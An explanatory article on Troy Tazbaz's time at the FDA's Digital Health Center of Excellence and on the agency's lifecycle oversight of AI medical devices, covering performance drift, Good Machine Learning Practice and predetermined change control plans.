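# Troy Tazbaz on lifecycle oversight of AI medical devices and predetermined change control plans

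## Tazbaz's role at the FDA and the problem of devices that change

Troy Tazbaz is a technology executive who directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 30 January 2023 to 31 January 2025. The FDA decides which medical devices may go on sale in the United States, and the Digital Health Center is its office for policy on medical software. That software includes AI-enabled devices, in which an AI model performs some or all of the medical function, such as marking a suspected tumour on a scan or detecting an irregular heartbeat. Tazbaz argued publicly that a single review before sale cannot establish how such a device will perform later, and that oversight has to run from design through everyday use. Regulators call this a total product lifecycle approach. It predates his appointment, and much of the policy based on it was already under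 way when he arrived.

His background was in cloud computing rather than medicine. He spent 11 years at Oracle. According to Aspen Ideas' speaker biography, *Troy Tazbaz*, he worked on building and scaling the company's cloud business and became a senior vice president. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that he succeeded Brendan O'Leary, the acting director, at the FDA. He announced his departure from the agency on LinkedIn on his last day. In the post, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA digital director Troy Tazbaz departs the agency*, he thanked his superiors for letting him approach the job "with a bit of unconventionality" and wrote that "process innovation will be as important as product innovation" in modernising health care. The Org's staff directory entry, *Troy Tazbaz*, lists him as back at Oracle from February 2025.

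The office he ran is young and has less power than its name suggests. The FDA launched it in September 2020 inside the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which handles devices. Its staff write and coordinate digital health policy, train and advise device reviewers, work with foreign regulators and answer questions from developers (more than 700 in 2022, according to the FDA (2023) bulletin announcing Tazbaz's appointment). FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence* says that the office supports the review of digital health products but "is not responsible for making marketing authorization decisions". The agency's ordinary review process determines whether a device may go on sale. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices does not bind manufacturers either, and where the agency lacks a legal power, only Congress can grant it.

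That left a director able to draft, advise and bring people together. Tazbaz did the last of these. During his tenure, the FDA set up a Digital Health Advisory Committee to advise on questions that cut across medical specialties, and the committee discussed generative AI at its first meeting, in November 2024. MedTech Dive credited him with guiding the agency's policymaking on AI and medical software over the two years, which seems fair as long as "guiding" isn't taken to mean that he made the final decisions.

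### How a device gets authorised, and what happens when it changes

Before selling most devices of any real risk, a manufacturer files a marketing submission with the FDA. Which kind depends on how much harm the device could do and on whether anything like it already exists. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) sets out three routes:

- 510(k) notification, which takes its name from a section of the device law, is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. The comparison covers intended use (the medical purpose and the patients), technological characteristics and performance testing.
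- De Novo classification is for a device of low or moderate risk that is new in kind, so that no suitable predicate exists.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence for the device itself.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, counting from the first in 1995. Most were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, and most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

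Each route ends with the FDA judging one version of a product. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely the same while in use. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, likewise describe the agency's frameworks as built for static devices. This works tolerably well for a hip implant or a blood-pressure cuff. Software changes more often, and the FDA has responded by sorting the changes by risk.

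A device with 510(k) clearance needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. *Indeterminate Change* (Lenz, Baumhardt and Javitt, 2024), an analysis on a blog about FDA law, summarises the agency's long-standing guidance that a change meets this test if it introduces a new risk or significantly modifies an existing one. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasoning in its own files and proceeds without a new 510(k). A device with premarket approval needs a supplemental application for changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

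AI models fare badly under this test. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, anticipated that many changes to AI software would involve retraining on new data or altering the model's architecture, and would be subject to review under the existing guidance. There is good reason for this, since a retrained model is in effect a new model, and a better average score can hide worse results for some group of patients. But review delays updates. O'Leary, then the office's deputy director, acknowledged the problem at a conference in September 2022, a few months before Tazbaz arrived. Fierce Healthcare's *Former Oracle exec Troy Tazbaz tapped as FDA director of digital health* quoted him as saying that consumers expect products to keep pace and that the "FDA's modifications framework is really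 difficult with that".

### Locked models, adaptive models and drift

The 2019 paper described locked and adaptive models as two ends of a spectrum. A locked model always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive model changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one answer in March and another in June. The FDA split that process into two stages. The model first learns, for example from new cases added to its training data, and an update then puts the new version into use. At the time, the AI software the agency had authorised was typically locked.

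A manufacturer can replace a locked model by training, testing and releasing a new one, which is then locked too. Under the ordinary rules, however, the manufacturer must go back to the FDA before releasing a significantly different version.

Adaptive models pose an obvious regulatory problem because the product in the hospital gradually becomes different from the one the FDA reviewed. It is easier to miss that a locked model's accuracy can also change, usually because patients, equipment or clinical practice have changed. This is called performance drift. Suppose a company trains an image reader on scans from one hospital, and the hospital then buys new scanners whose images have slightly different contrast and noise. The software does the same calculation as before, but on images unlike those it was trained on, so it may raise more false alarms or miss more disease.

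Something similar happened in Britain. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system for reading mammograms, using the records of 115,973 women from five screening services. The system found more cancers overall than the first human reader. But on images from one manufacturer's machines, its recall rate (the share of women it would call back for further tests) was 6.3% for the older scanner model and 10.9% for the newer one. The two rates come from different groups of women, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap, though the researchers interpreted it as a shift in the images reaching the system.

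They then ran the system at 12 London sites over the winter of 2023–24 without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall, using data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team moved the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

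The system could still rank cancers above healthy breasts as well as before. On the standard measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.98 both on the old records and in the live run. The cut-off was wrong for the new setting, and Kelly and colleagues could correct it without retraining the system. They attributed the problem to a combination of causes, including newer scanners, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective since 2016. They expected that a larger change in imaging might require a retrained model. The drift was mild and repairable, and the researchers were looking for it, but in routine use it would have sent many healthy women for unnecessary tests. Correcting the cut-off also changed how the device performs, and a change of that kind might require a US manufacturer to file again.

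### The policy Tazbaz inherited

The FDA had been working on this for almost four years when he joined. It released the discussion paper on 2 April 2019, and Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019), a law firm's note, called it the agency's first policy document on a possible approach to AI devices. The paper set no requirements, but in it the FDA asked 18 questions and suggested that a manufacturer could describe its intended future changes, and the method for making them safely, in the original submission. The FDA could then review that plan together with the device. It called this a "predetermined change control plan", now usually shortened to PCCP. The manufacturer would only need to document changes that stayed within the plan.

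One of the paper's invented examples is software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan covers reducing false alarms without losing sensitivity. The manufacturer retrains the model, confirms on separate data that false alarms have fallen and sensitivity has held, updates the labelling, tells users, and releases the new version without further review. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants to advertise it as a predictor. The plan doesn't cover that use or include methods that can test it, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

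In exchange for this freedom, the FDA would have expected manufacturers to monitor performance in real use, report to the agency periodically and be open with users about updates. The FDA was therefore already proposing a lifecycle approach, under that name, in 2019. It also admitted that the scheme "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully".

The agency did not wait for that authority before trying the idea. It had already reviewed plans for modifications to certain genetic-sequencing tests, and in February 2020 it announced the De Novo authorisation of software that guides users through a heart ultrasound, with a change plan included. The FDA's *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021), which appeared that January, cited the ultrasound case as a sign of progress. The plan answered hundreds of comments on the 2019 paper with five actions:

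- draft guidance on change plans
- support for Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP), meaning shared standards for developing medical AI
- more transparency for patients and other users
- research on methods to detect bias and test robustness
- pilot projects on monitoring performance in real use

Bakul Patel, who directed the office at the time, described the plan in the FDA's press release as "a holistic approach based on total product lifecycle oversight". That was two years before Tazbaz took the job. The plan was not binding. The agency aimed to publish the draft guidance on change plans in 2021 but missed that goal by more than a year.

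Meanwhile, on 29 December 2022, Congress's year-end spending package added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main statute on devices. Under this section, now *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, if the FDA has approved or cleared a change plan for a device, a change consistent with that plan needs no supplemental application (for a device with premarket approval) and no new notification (for one with 510(k) clearance). The section does not mention De Novo, although the FDA had authorized the ultrasound software through that route. It applies to all kinds of devices, whether or not they use AI.

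It requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product authorised on a promise to improve it. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended. Under the last clause, a company seeking 510(k) clearance for a new device may use as a predicate only the version of an older device that the FDA cleared or approved, not a version that its maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise the FDA could clear a new device based on its equivalence to software that no reviewer had examined.

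Section 515C turned an experiment into a general power a month before Tazbaz started at the FDA. The FDA published its draft guidance on change plans for AI devices on 3 April 2023, about two months after he started, and its bulletin presented the draft as the next step in the 2021 action plan. He may have helped with the final wording, but he can hardly have originated the draft. He did not originate GMLP either, since the term appears in the 2019 paper and the US, Canadian and British regulators issued their ten joint principles in 2021.

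Only Tazbaz's public statements and the work he put his name to can be attributed to him personally. The guidance the FDA issued during his tenure, between January 2023 and January 2025, is the agency's work, and an outsider cannot tell how much of any one document came from him. It includes the final change-plan guidance for AI devices, issued in 2024, and a broader draft on AI devices from the last days of the Biden administration. Tazbaz himself argued for lifecycle oversight in public, including at an industry conference in October 2024.

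## The case for overseeing AI devices throughout their life

Tazbaz made his public case for lifecycle oversight in 2024, in two short posts on the FDA's website and an interview. The first post, *The Promise Artificial Intelligence Holds for Improving Health Care*, is a general appeal to developers and hospitals to agree on shared standards. He wrote the second, *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, with John Nicol, a digital health specialist in his office. It divides the life of an AI product into seven phases. The post was out by 5 August, when McCarty (2024) reported on it in *US FDA sounds off on AI life cycle management principles*. AdvaMed (2024), a large trade association for device makers, released the interview on its podcast, *Medtech POV*, on 1 August.

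He never laid the argument out in order. Pieced together from these texts, it has four steps:

1. How well an AI model performs depends on the data behind it and on the setting where people use it.
2. The data and the setting change after release, and sometimes the model does too.
3. A test before sale therefore captures performance at one moment and under one set of conditions.
4. So someone has to keep gathering evidence of safety for as long as the device is in use.

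The first step, which concerns data, is the least controversial. Tazbaz wanted developers to train a model on data that match its "intent and risk profile" and to test it on data that represent the patients it will serve. The British mammogram system had different recall rates on two scanner models, which shows why the choice of data matters.

Tazbaz came closest to the third step in the interview, when AdvaMed's president, Scott Whitaker, asked what he would tell Congress as it drafted laws on AI devices. He contrasted AI with "traditional static medical devices". He said that how a company deploys and monitors a model matters as well as how it trains it, and that any legislation has to cover performance after sale. The fourth step appears in the first post, where he called for continuous monitoring "before, during, and after deployment" so that developers find problems before performance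 becomes unsatisfactory.

If the first three steps hold, a review before sale is not enough by itself, but they don't settle how much monitoring a device needs or who should do it. Neither post gives an example of a device whose accuracy fell, or an estimate of how often that happens. An opponent could accept the premises and still prefer a cheaper remedy, such as authorising a device only for the scanners and patients on which its maker tested it. That would deal with known differences, but would do less about a gradual, unnoticed change in the mix of patients.

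Tazbaz gave the agency too much credit when he also told Whitaker that monitoring performance after sale "is what FDA has always done". As the legal scholar Barry Solaiman notes in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), manufacturers have long had to report serious injuries and malfunctions. Reporting these is different from measuring a device's accuracy. When software misses a cancer on a scan, the radiologist sees an ordinary result and has nothing to report until the cancer is found.

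### Do the devices keep learning?

In the second post, Tazbaz and Nicol described AI applications as "designed to continuously learn and adapt in real-world health care settings". This description is mostly wrong for the devices hospitals buy, since device regulation has typically covered locked algorithms, as Solaiman notes.

Tazbaz had been more careful a few weeks earlier. In an FDA statement of 13 June, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Tazbaz (2024) wrote that such products "can potentially learn from real-world use" and may use what they learn to improve "in some situations". The post with Nicol may be worded more strongly because it was largely about generative AI, which developers may update often, but its sentence covers AI applications in general.

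One good review is not enough even for a device that never learns after release, because the performance of locked models can drift too. The slip matters because it invites the reply that most devices are locked and so need only one review. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators from several countries coordinate, warns in its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, that outputs can become less accurate "even though the model(s) have not changed". The British mammogram system, which nobody had retrained, is an example.

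Users change too. People tend to rely on an automated system over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. According to IMDRF, this bias may develop over time and not show up in testing or early use. A radiologist who checks every flagged image closely in the first month may no longer do so by the third year. The radiologist and the software together would then miss more disease, even if the software were still as accurate as before.

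The second premise is therefore sounder without the claim about continuous learning, because surroundings change whether or not the model does, which is enough for the argument. The remedy may differ, though. A regulator has to ask whether the current version of an adaptive model is still the device it authorised, while a locked model is known software that may no longer suit the hospital. IMDRF points out that a manufacturer that finds drift may need to change the labelling or re-evaluate the device, and may not need to update the model.

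### The seven phases

Lifecycle management is much older than medical AI. Tazbaz and Nicol trace it to the software industry of the 1960s, and they built their version by mapping the phases of ordinary software development onto AI. The FDA reused it that November in a briefing paper for its advisory committee, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), which has a plain description of each phase:

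1. Planning and design: the developer sets the goals and requirements and chooses the type of model.
2. Data collection and management: the developer gathers and organises data for training and testing.
3. Model building and tuning: the developer trains the model and refines it.
4. Verification and validation: testers check whether the model is accurate and reliable enough for its purpose.
5. Deployment: the developer fits the model into the place where people will use it.
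6. Operation and monitoring: staff watch the running product, fix faults and make updates.
7. Real-world performance evaluation: the developer measures results in actual use and compares them with a baseline.

The diagram is a wheel, as MedTech Dive reported, and the seventh phase leads back to planning. A second version, FDA's *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*, lists eight to ten topics under each phase and shows that risk management and cybersecurity apply to every phase.

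Tazbaz and Nicol showed how the diagram might be used with one topic from the second phase, "data suitability". A developer would first look for relevant standards and for ways to measure the quality of the data, how well they cover the population, and where they came from. The developer would then look for tools to prepare the data and detect bias. The post's example ends there, but it could be continued with a mammogram reader.

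To assess quality, the developer would check whether images are missing and whether the recorded diagnoses agree with later biopsies. Coverage would include patients' age, ethnicity and breast density. It should also include the scanners, since IMDRF wants data to represent equipment and collection sites as well as patients. To document provenance, the developer would record which hospitals supplied the images and in which years, which can expose less obvious problems. For instance, routine hospital records reflect decisions doctors made partly because of cost or a patient's preferences, and a model trained on them may not work as well elsewhere.

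These records are useful again after release. In the seventh phase, the developer collects data from live use and compares performance with the baseline. If accuracy has fallen, a record that the training images came from older scanners gives the developer a possible cause to check first. Without that record, the developer would have little evidence to explain the drop.

None of this is binding, and the November briefing paper was explicitly for discussion only. Tazbaz and Nicol found that early AI standards often covered the lifecycle in general terms and lacked detail, so they offered their model as a "guide, or playbook" for assessing standards and finding gaps. Their diagram has the same weakness, since it lists "model drift detection" in the sixth phase without indicating how much drift is too much. They hoped that others would develop the idea into something like a checklist for developers.

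The scheme has lasted, at least in outline. IMDRF's 2026 draft has nearly the same seven phases and adds an eighth, "sunsetting", in which the manufacturer carries out an orderly withdrawal of the device, warns users in good time and keeps the necessary records. Tazbaz and Nicol had mentioned retirement as part of ordinary software lifecycles but left it off their wheel. It is unclear whether the draft drew on their post, which is not in its list of references, though IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* page lists an FDA official, Matthew Diamond, as one of the working group's two chairs. The draft is non-binding, and IMDRF describes it as neither regulation nor guidance.

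### Good Machine Learning Practice

The ten GMLP principles are the nearest thing to agreed content for these phases. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued them on 27 October 2021. The original text, in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), runs in roughly the order of the lifecycle:

- **Planning and engineering.** Experts from several disciplines contribute throughout the product's life (principle 1). Developers follow good software and security practice and record their decisions (2).
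- **Data.** Study participants and datasets represent the intended patients (3). Training data are independent of test data (4). The reference answers, against which developers judge the model, come from the best available methods (5).
- **Model building.** The design suits the available data and the intended use, and guards against known risks (6). One such risk is overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.
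- **Testing.** Developers assess the human and the AI as a team (7) and test the device in clinically relevant conditions (8).
- **Release and use.** Users get clear, essential information (9). Developers monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining (10).

Principle 4 requires more than not using the same scan for both training and testing. If images of a patient's left breast are in the training set and images of her right breast are in the test set, the model may do well partly because it was trained on the same patient. The same can happen when all the images come from one hospital, so the regulators ask developers to consider whether the two sets share patients, sites or ways of acquiring data. Principle 7 matters because a model that is accurate on its own may still do harm if doctors misread its output or trust it too much.

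The principles cover what happens after sale in less detail. When IMDRF matched them to its lifecycle in 2026, it assigned five to verification and validation, but only principle 10 to each of deployment, operations and real-world evaluation. The heading of principle 10 describes developers monitoring their models, but under the explanation that follows, models need only "have the capability to be monitored". A manufacturer could build in that capability and then make little use of it. The 2021 text therefore gives Tazbaz's argument little support on oversight after sale, where it needs support most.

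An international version of the 2021 principles, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), is dated 27 January, four days before his tenure ended. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called its principles "practically identical" to those of 2021. That is fair for the headings, except that the first now includes understanding the device's intended use. The explanations under them changed more, and several of the changes concern performance over time. Principle 3 now covers the data used for monitoring, and under it developers should identify groups for whom a model may underperform "including over time". Principle 7 adds overreliance and foreseeable misuse. Principle 10 calls for an "appropriate level of ongoing monitoring" with a risk-based focus, but still only for the capability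 to monitor. The FDA has adopted the IMDRF text as its reference, and its *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* page now directs readers there.

### Who needs to know what

Monitoring also depends on what people know about the device. Hospital staff can hardly notice a fall in accuracy if nobody told them how accurate the device was. The three regulators addressed this in joint principles on transparency, published on 13 June 2024, which expand on GMLP principles 7 and 9. These were their third joint set, after GMLP and a set on change plans, and Tazbaz announced them in the statement quoted above.

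FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's purpose, development, performance and, when available, its "logic", meaning the basis for a result. The audiences include the doctors who use the device, patients, and the administrators and insurers who make decisions about it.

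Each group needs different information at different times. A hospital deciding whether to buy a mammogram reader would want results for patient groups like its own, a description of the training and test data, including any known gaps, and instructions for testing the software locally before relying on it. A radiologist in the middle of a reading session has little use for a long document but could use an on-screen warning when an image is unlike those the developer used to test the system. Both should hear promptly about updates and newly discovered problems.

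The regulators recommend designing the information around the people who will use it and the work they do. They suggest putting it in the software itself where possible, with the most important points first, in plain or technical language depending on the reader. They present these recommendations as good practice and set no minimum. They recommend sharing the model's logic only when it is available and easy to understand, which is a sensible limit but leaves the manufacturer a lot of discretion.

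### Is the lifecycle wide enough?

Solaiman agrees that oversight should continue after approval, but he argues that the FDA's lifecycle leaves out too much, above all the patient. He proposes a "True Lifecycle Approach" that applies principles of medical law and ethics during research, market approval and use in practice. He sees the FDA's version as a scheme for approving devices and monitoring their safety and effectiveness, one that gives patients no way to refuse the use of AI in their care, appeal against its output or obtain redress. He observes that even the transparency principles come close to informed consent without addressing it directly.

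Solaiman's models come from the Gulf. In Qatar, he led a project that produced voluntary guidelines for researchers, with a checklist that prompts them to consider ethnicity, citizenship and language when recording gaps in their data. Saudi Arabia's regulator requires manufacturers to monitor AI devices continuously after sale. Dubai has a binding policy that requires health AI to include a way to challenge significant decisions. It also requires users to report incidents to the health authority, which can inspect and impose sanctions. If a hospital's AI system gave a wrong recommendation and a patient was harmed, the FDA's approach might lead the manufacturer to find and correct the fault. Under Solaiman's approach, the patient would also have a way to complain, and investigators would have records going back to the research stage.

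He is less convincing when he writes that the FDA offers little at the research stage. The first three phases of Tazbaz and Nicol's lifecycle cover that work and include ethics, fairness and reducing bias. Researchers don't have to follow them, but the Qatari guidelines aren't binding either.

His description is accurate on patients' rights. Whether the omission is a fault depends on what one expects a device regulator to do. The FDA's authority covers products that meet the legal definition of a device, as its briefing paper reminded its advisory committee, and some administrative uses of AI in hospitals fall outside it. Solaiman acknowledges that the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine. Consent and malpractice belong largely to other areas of law, and the FDA could not simply take them over. A narrower remit is also more practical, because reviewers can check a claim about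 accuracy against test results but would find it much harder to assess respect for a patient's autonomy from a manufacturer's file.

Solaiman concedes that his research phase would be hard to fit into the FDA's existing bureaucracy and might duplicate the work of research ethics boards. He also acknowledges that few places have enough people who understand AI, medicine, law and ethics, and that the Gulf examples work partly because those countries have compact health systems and strong central government. He says his approach could add red tape and duplicate paperwork without making patients safer, and he suggests building it into existing reviews where possible.

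These concessions make a good case for leaving patients' rights to other institutions, but a weaker one for leaving hospitals to them, because the FDA's own lifecycle approach cannot work without hospitals. Tazbaz called quality assurance a "shared responsibility" and looked to developers, health care organisations and the federal government to work out good practice together. IMDRF notes that manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring their devices, but much of the data they need comes from the hospitals and other sites that use the devices.

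## Predetermined change control plans: which updates can skip a new review

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make changes to a device without a new FDA review if the agency has examined those changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled*, final guidance issued on 4 December 2024, gives the fullest account of what a plan should contain. Plans are optional, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow it to skip the review.

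### From submission to update

The manufacturer writes the plan as a separate section of its marketing submission, and reviewers assess the device and the plan together. They must be satisfied that the device would stay safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to its predicate, with each listed change. If they are not, they can ask for revisions. If problems remain, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and may still get the device authorised without it. A manufacturer whose device is already on sale can add a plan through a new submission.

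The manufacturer checks each significant change against the plan. If the plan includes the change and the company followed the agreed methods, it can release the new version and record the change in its own files. If the plan doesn't include the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the plan includes the change but the company used other methods, it will probably need a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would otherwise have needed one. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can go to court to have the device seized or its sale stopped.

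The manufacturer still has to produce the evidence it would have sent to the FDA, but no reviewer sees the results before the update is released. The agency reviews the test methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and the company decides whether the update meets them. When the company later files for another change, it summarises the updates it has made under the plan, and the FDA does not intend to review them again.

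The company's quality system, meaning its internal procedures for design, testing and records, therefore matters a great deal. For a device that needs premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance for this only when the failure could seriously endanger health. The weaker check usually applies, because most AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route.

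### What the plan contains

A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the intended changes and the reason for each. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also state how often updates will come, whether software or people will implement them, and whether every customer gets the same version or some hospitals get their own.

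In *FDA PCCP*, Espinosa, who runs a company that advises device makers on cybersecurity, gives "periodic model retraining" as an example of an entry that is too vague. His more specific version commits the manufacturer to retraining every quarter on chest CT images from the same five clinical sites, with the same model architecture and intended use, and only when the new batch has at least 5,000 confirmed labels.

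The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It covers four things:

- **Data management:** how the company will collect new data, establish the correct answers and keep test data away from the people training the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or observed drift.
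- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, meaning the results an update must achieve before release.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version reaches users, what the company tells them, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

In the FDA's intensive-care example, carried over from the 2019 paper, an update must significantly reduce false alarms to be accepted. It must also keep sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the software catches) within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the score, should then be above 88%, because a model can score well on a small test by chance. If the retrained model catches 895 of 1,000 emergencies,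 it scores 89.5%, but the interval's lower end is about 87.6%, so the update fails. If it catches 3,580 of 4,000, the score is the same, but the lower end is just above 88.5%, so the update meets the sensitivity requirement.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If they compared it only with the previous version and allowed a 2-point drop in sensitivity, five updates in a row could each lose 1.5 points and pass, leaving sensitivity 7.5 points below the original device's.

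If an update fails testing, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not releasing the update. The one exception is that the manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong files, but the manufacturer decides what caused the failure, and repeated attempts raise the chance that the update passes by luck.

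In the third part, the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The assessment also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a manufacturer might plan to make an X-ray reader more sensitive and to extend it to more machines. Each change could be harmless alone, but together they might produce too many false alarms on the added machines.

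### Which changes fit

The guidance includes six invented devices, each with changes that its plan would and would not cover. Apart from the intensive-care monitor, they are:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera; a version for patients |
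| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients on whom data had been scarce | The same retraining, but judged against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound | Retraining that improves both sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in some of the children it already serves |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity; use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
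| Cancer-imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection without an unacceptable loss of accuracy | Use in patients outside the intended population; a changed drug dose |

Under section 515C, a change made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The maker of the feeding-tube software therefore could not have avoided a new review by listing the detection of collapsed lungs in a plan. In the FDA's example, the new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, but it still needs a review because it serves a different medical purpose.

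The FDA generally applies the same limit to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients named in its labelling). It reasons that reviewers would find most such changes hard to judge in advance. It allows for a few exceptions, such as specifying use with an additional component.

An update that stays within the intended use may still need a new review. The shoulder device was already authorised for children, and the retrained model was better for some of them, but the manufacturer had not listed that change in its plan. The ventilator company's plan did include its change, but the company then could not follow its own protocol.

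### From the 2023 draft to the current version

The FDA's draft guidance (2023) was for "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled" software, and its recommendations were for machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from data. The final version covers all AI-enabled devices and drops machine learning from the title. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) that this "theoretically" brings in more products. It may not bring in many in practice, since most of the submissions with plans that the FDA had reviewed were for machine-learning devices, and the agency tailored much of its advice to them.

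The FDA made few changes to the types of modification it would accept or to the required parts of a plan, according to Baumhardt (2025) in *Small Change*. RAPS (2024) also found many of the revisions minor, but noted a new section on version control. In its notice of the final guidance, the FDA listed further clarifications about labelling, public summaries and monitoring after sale. It also took new definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

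Under the final guidance, a device's labelling should tell users that it has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should leave out planned changes that the company hasn't released, because they could mislead doctors about the version they are using. The FDA also recommends that its public summary of a device include the planned changes and the performance each must reach, though companies can keep trade secrets out of it.

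The draft already covered updates that software makes without human involvement, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. In the final version, the FDA says only that it "will consider" plans for them. It acknowledges that these updates are more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit how far they can go, and advises talking to reviewers before filing. The provision had little immediate application because, according to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices then on the market were locked.

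The final version appeared eight weeks before Tazbaz left, and little about it suggests his personal involvement. His office was the contact point for questions about devices, but the FDA's associate commissioner for policy, P. Ritu Nalubola, signed the notice. The office's warmest endorsement came from one of its deputy directors, who spoke at an industry conference before the guidance was final and called the plans one of the "most significant regulatory advances over the last decade", according to Citeline's *Future PCCP Training Coming In Finalized Documents, FDA DHCoE Deputy Director Says*. The deputy also said that more training was needed to implement the plans consistently.

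The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, and its page for the guidance now carries that month's date. Some readers took it for a new policy. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, reported it as newly issued final guidance, but the contents they described, including a decision flowchart and example scenarios, match the 2024 text. The change seems to have been mainly political. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, a consultancy's newsletter, reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The 2024 version used definitions from the executive order and also cited the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, partly for a list of characteristics, such as disability, that manufacturers should consider when checking whether their data represent patients.

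The August 2025 version of the PCCP guidance was still current in late 2026. In February 2026, the FDA issued a final guidance on cybersecurity that bears on these plans but does not replace the PCCP guidance. As Espinosa explains, the cybersecurity guidance prescribes no template for a plan. A manufacturer should still consider whether an update, such as one that adds a software component, makes the device easier to attack. The FDA's broader August 2024 guidance on plans for all medical devices remains a draft.

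### Joint principles and the European test

The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA agreed on five principles for these plans in 2023, and Tazbaz's office led the work on the American side. FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* sets them out. A plan should be:

1. focused and bounded, with specific changes inside the original intended use and a way to stop or reverse an update that fails
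2. based on risk, including the risk from changes that accumulate
3. based on evidence, gathered before and after each change
4. transparent to users about the data, the testing and the device's performance
5. written with the total product lifecycle in mind

The international guiding principles for predetermined change control plans build on Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP), especially its tenth principle, on monitoring and retraining. They add little detail to the American guidance, and each country may run its own scheme differently.

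The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of whether a product conforms to the law after a "substantial modification", whereas a PCCP defines the changes that do not need a new submission. Espinosa warns that a change authorised under an American plan may still count as substantial in Europe. A company could therefore release a retrained model to American hospitals at once but need a new assessment before European hospitals could use it.

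### Changes nobody foresaw

These plans require a manufacturer to know, when it files, what it will want to change later, but the problems that make updates urgent are often the ones it did not expect. Adding a change to an authorised plan generally takes another marketing submission, which the plan was meant to avoid. Manufacturers also have reason to keep their plans narrow. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, and Espinosa advises writing the narrowest plan that covers the updates a company realistically expects, because reviewers are sceptical of broad ones.

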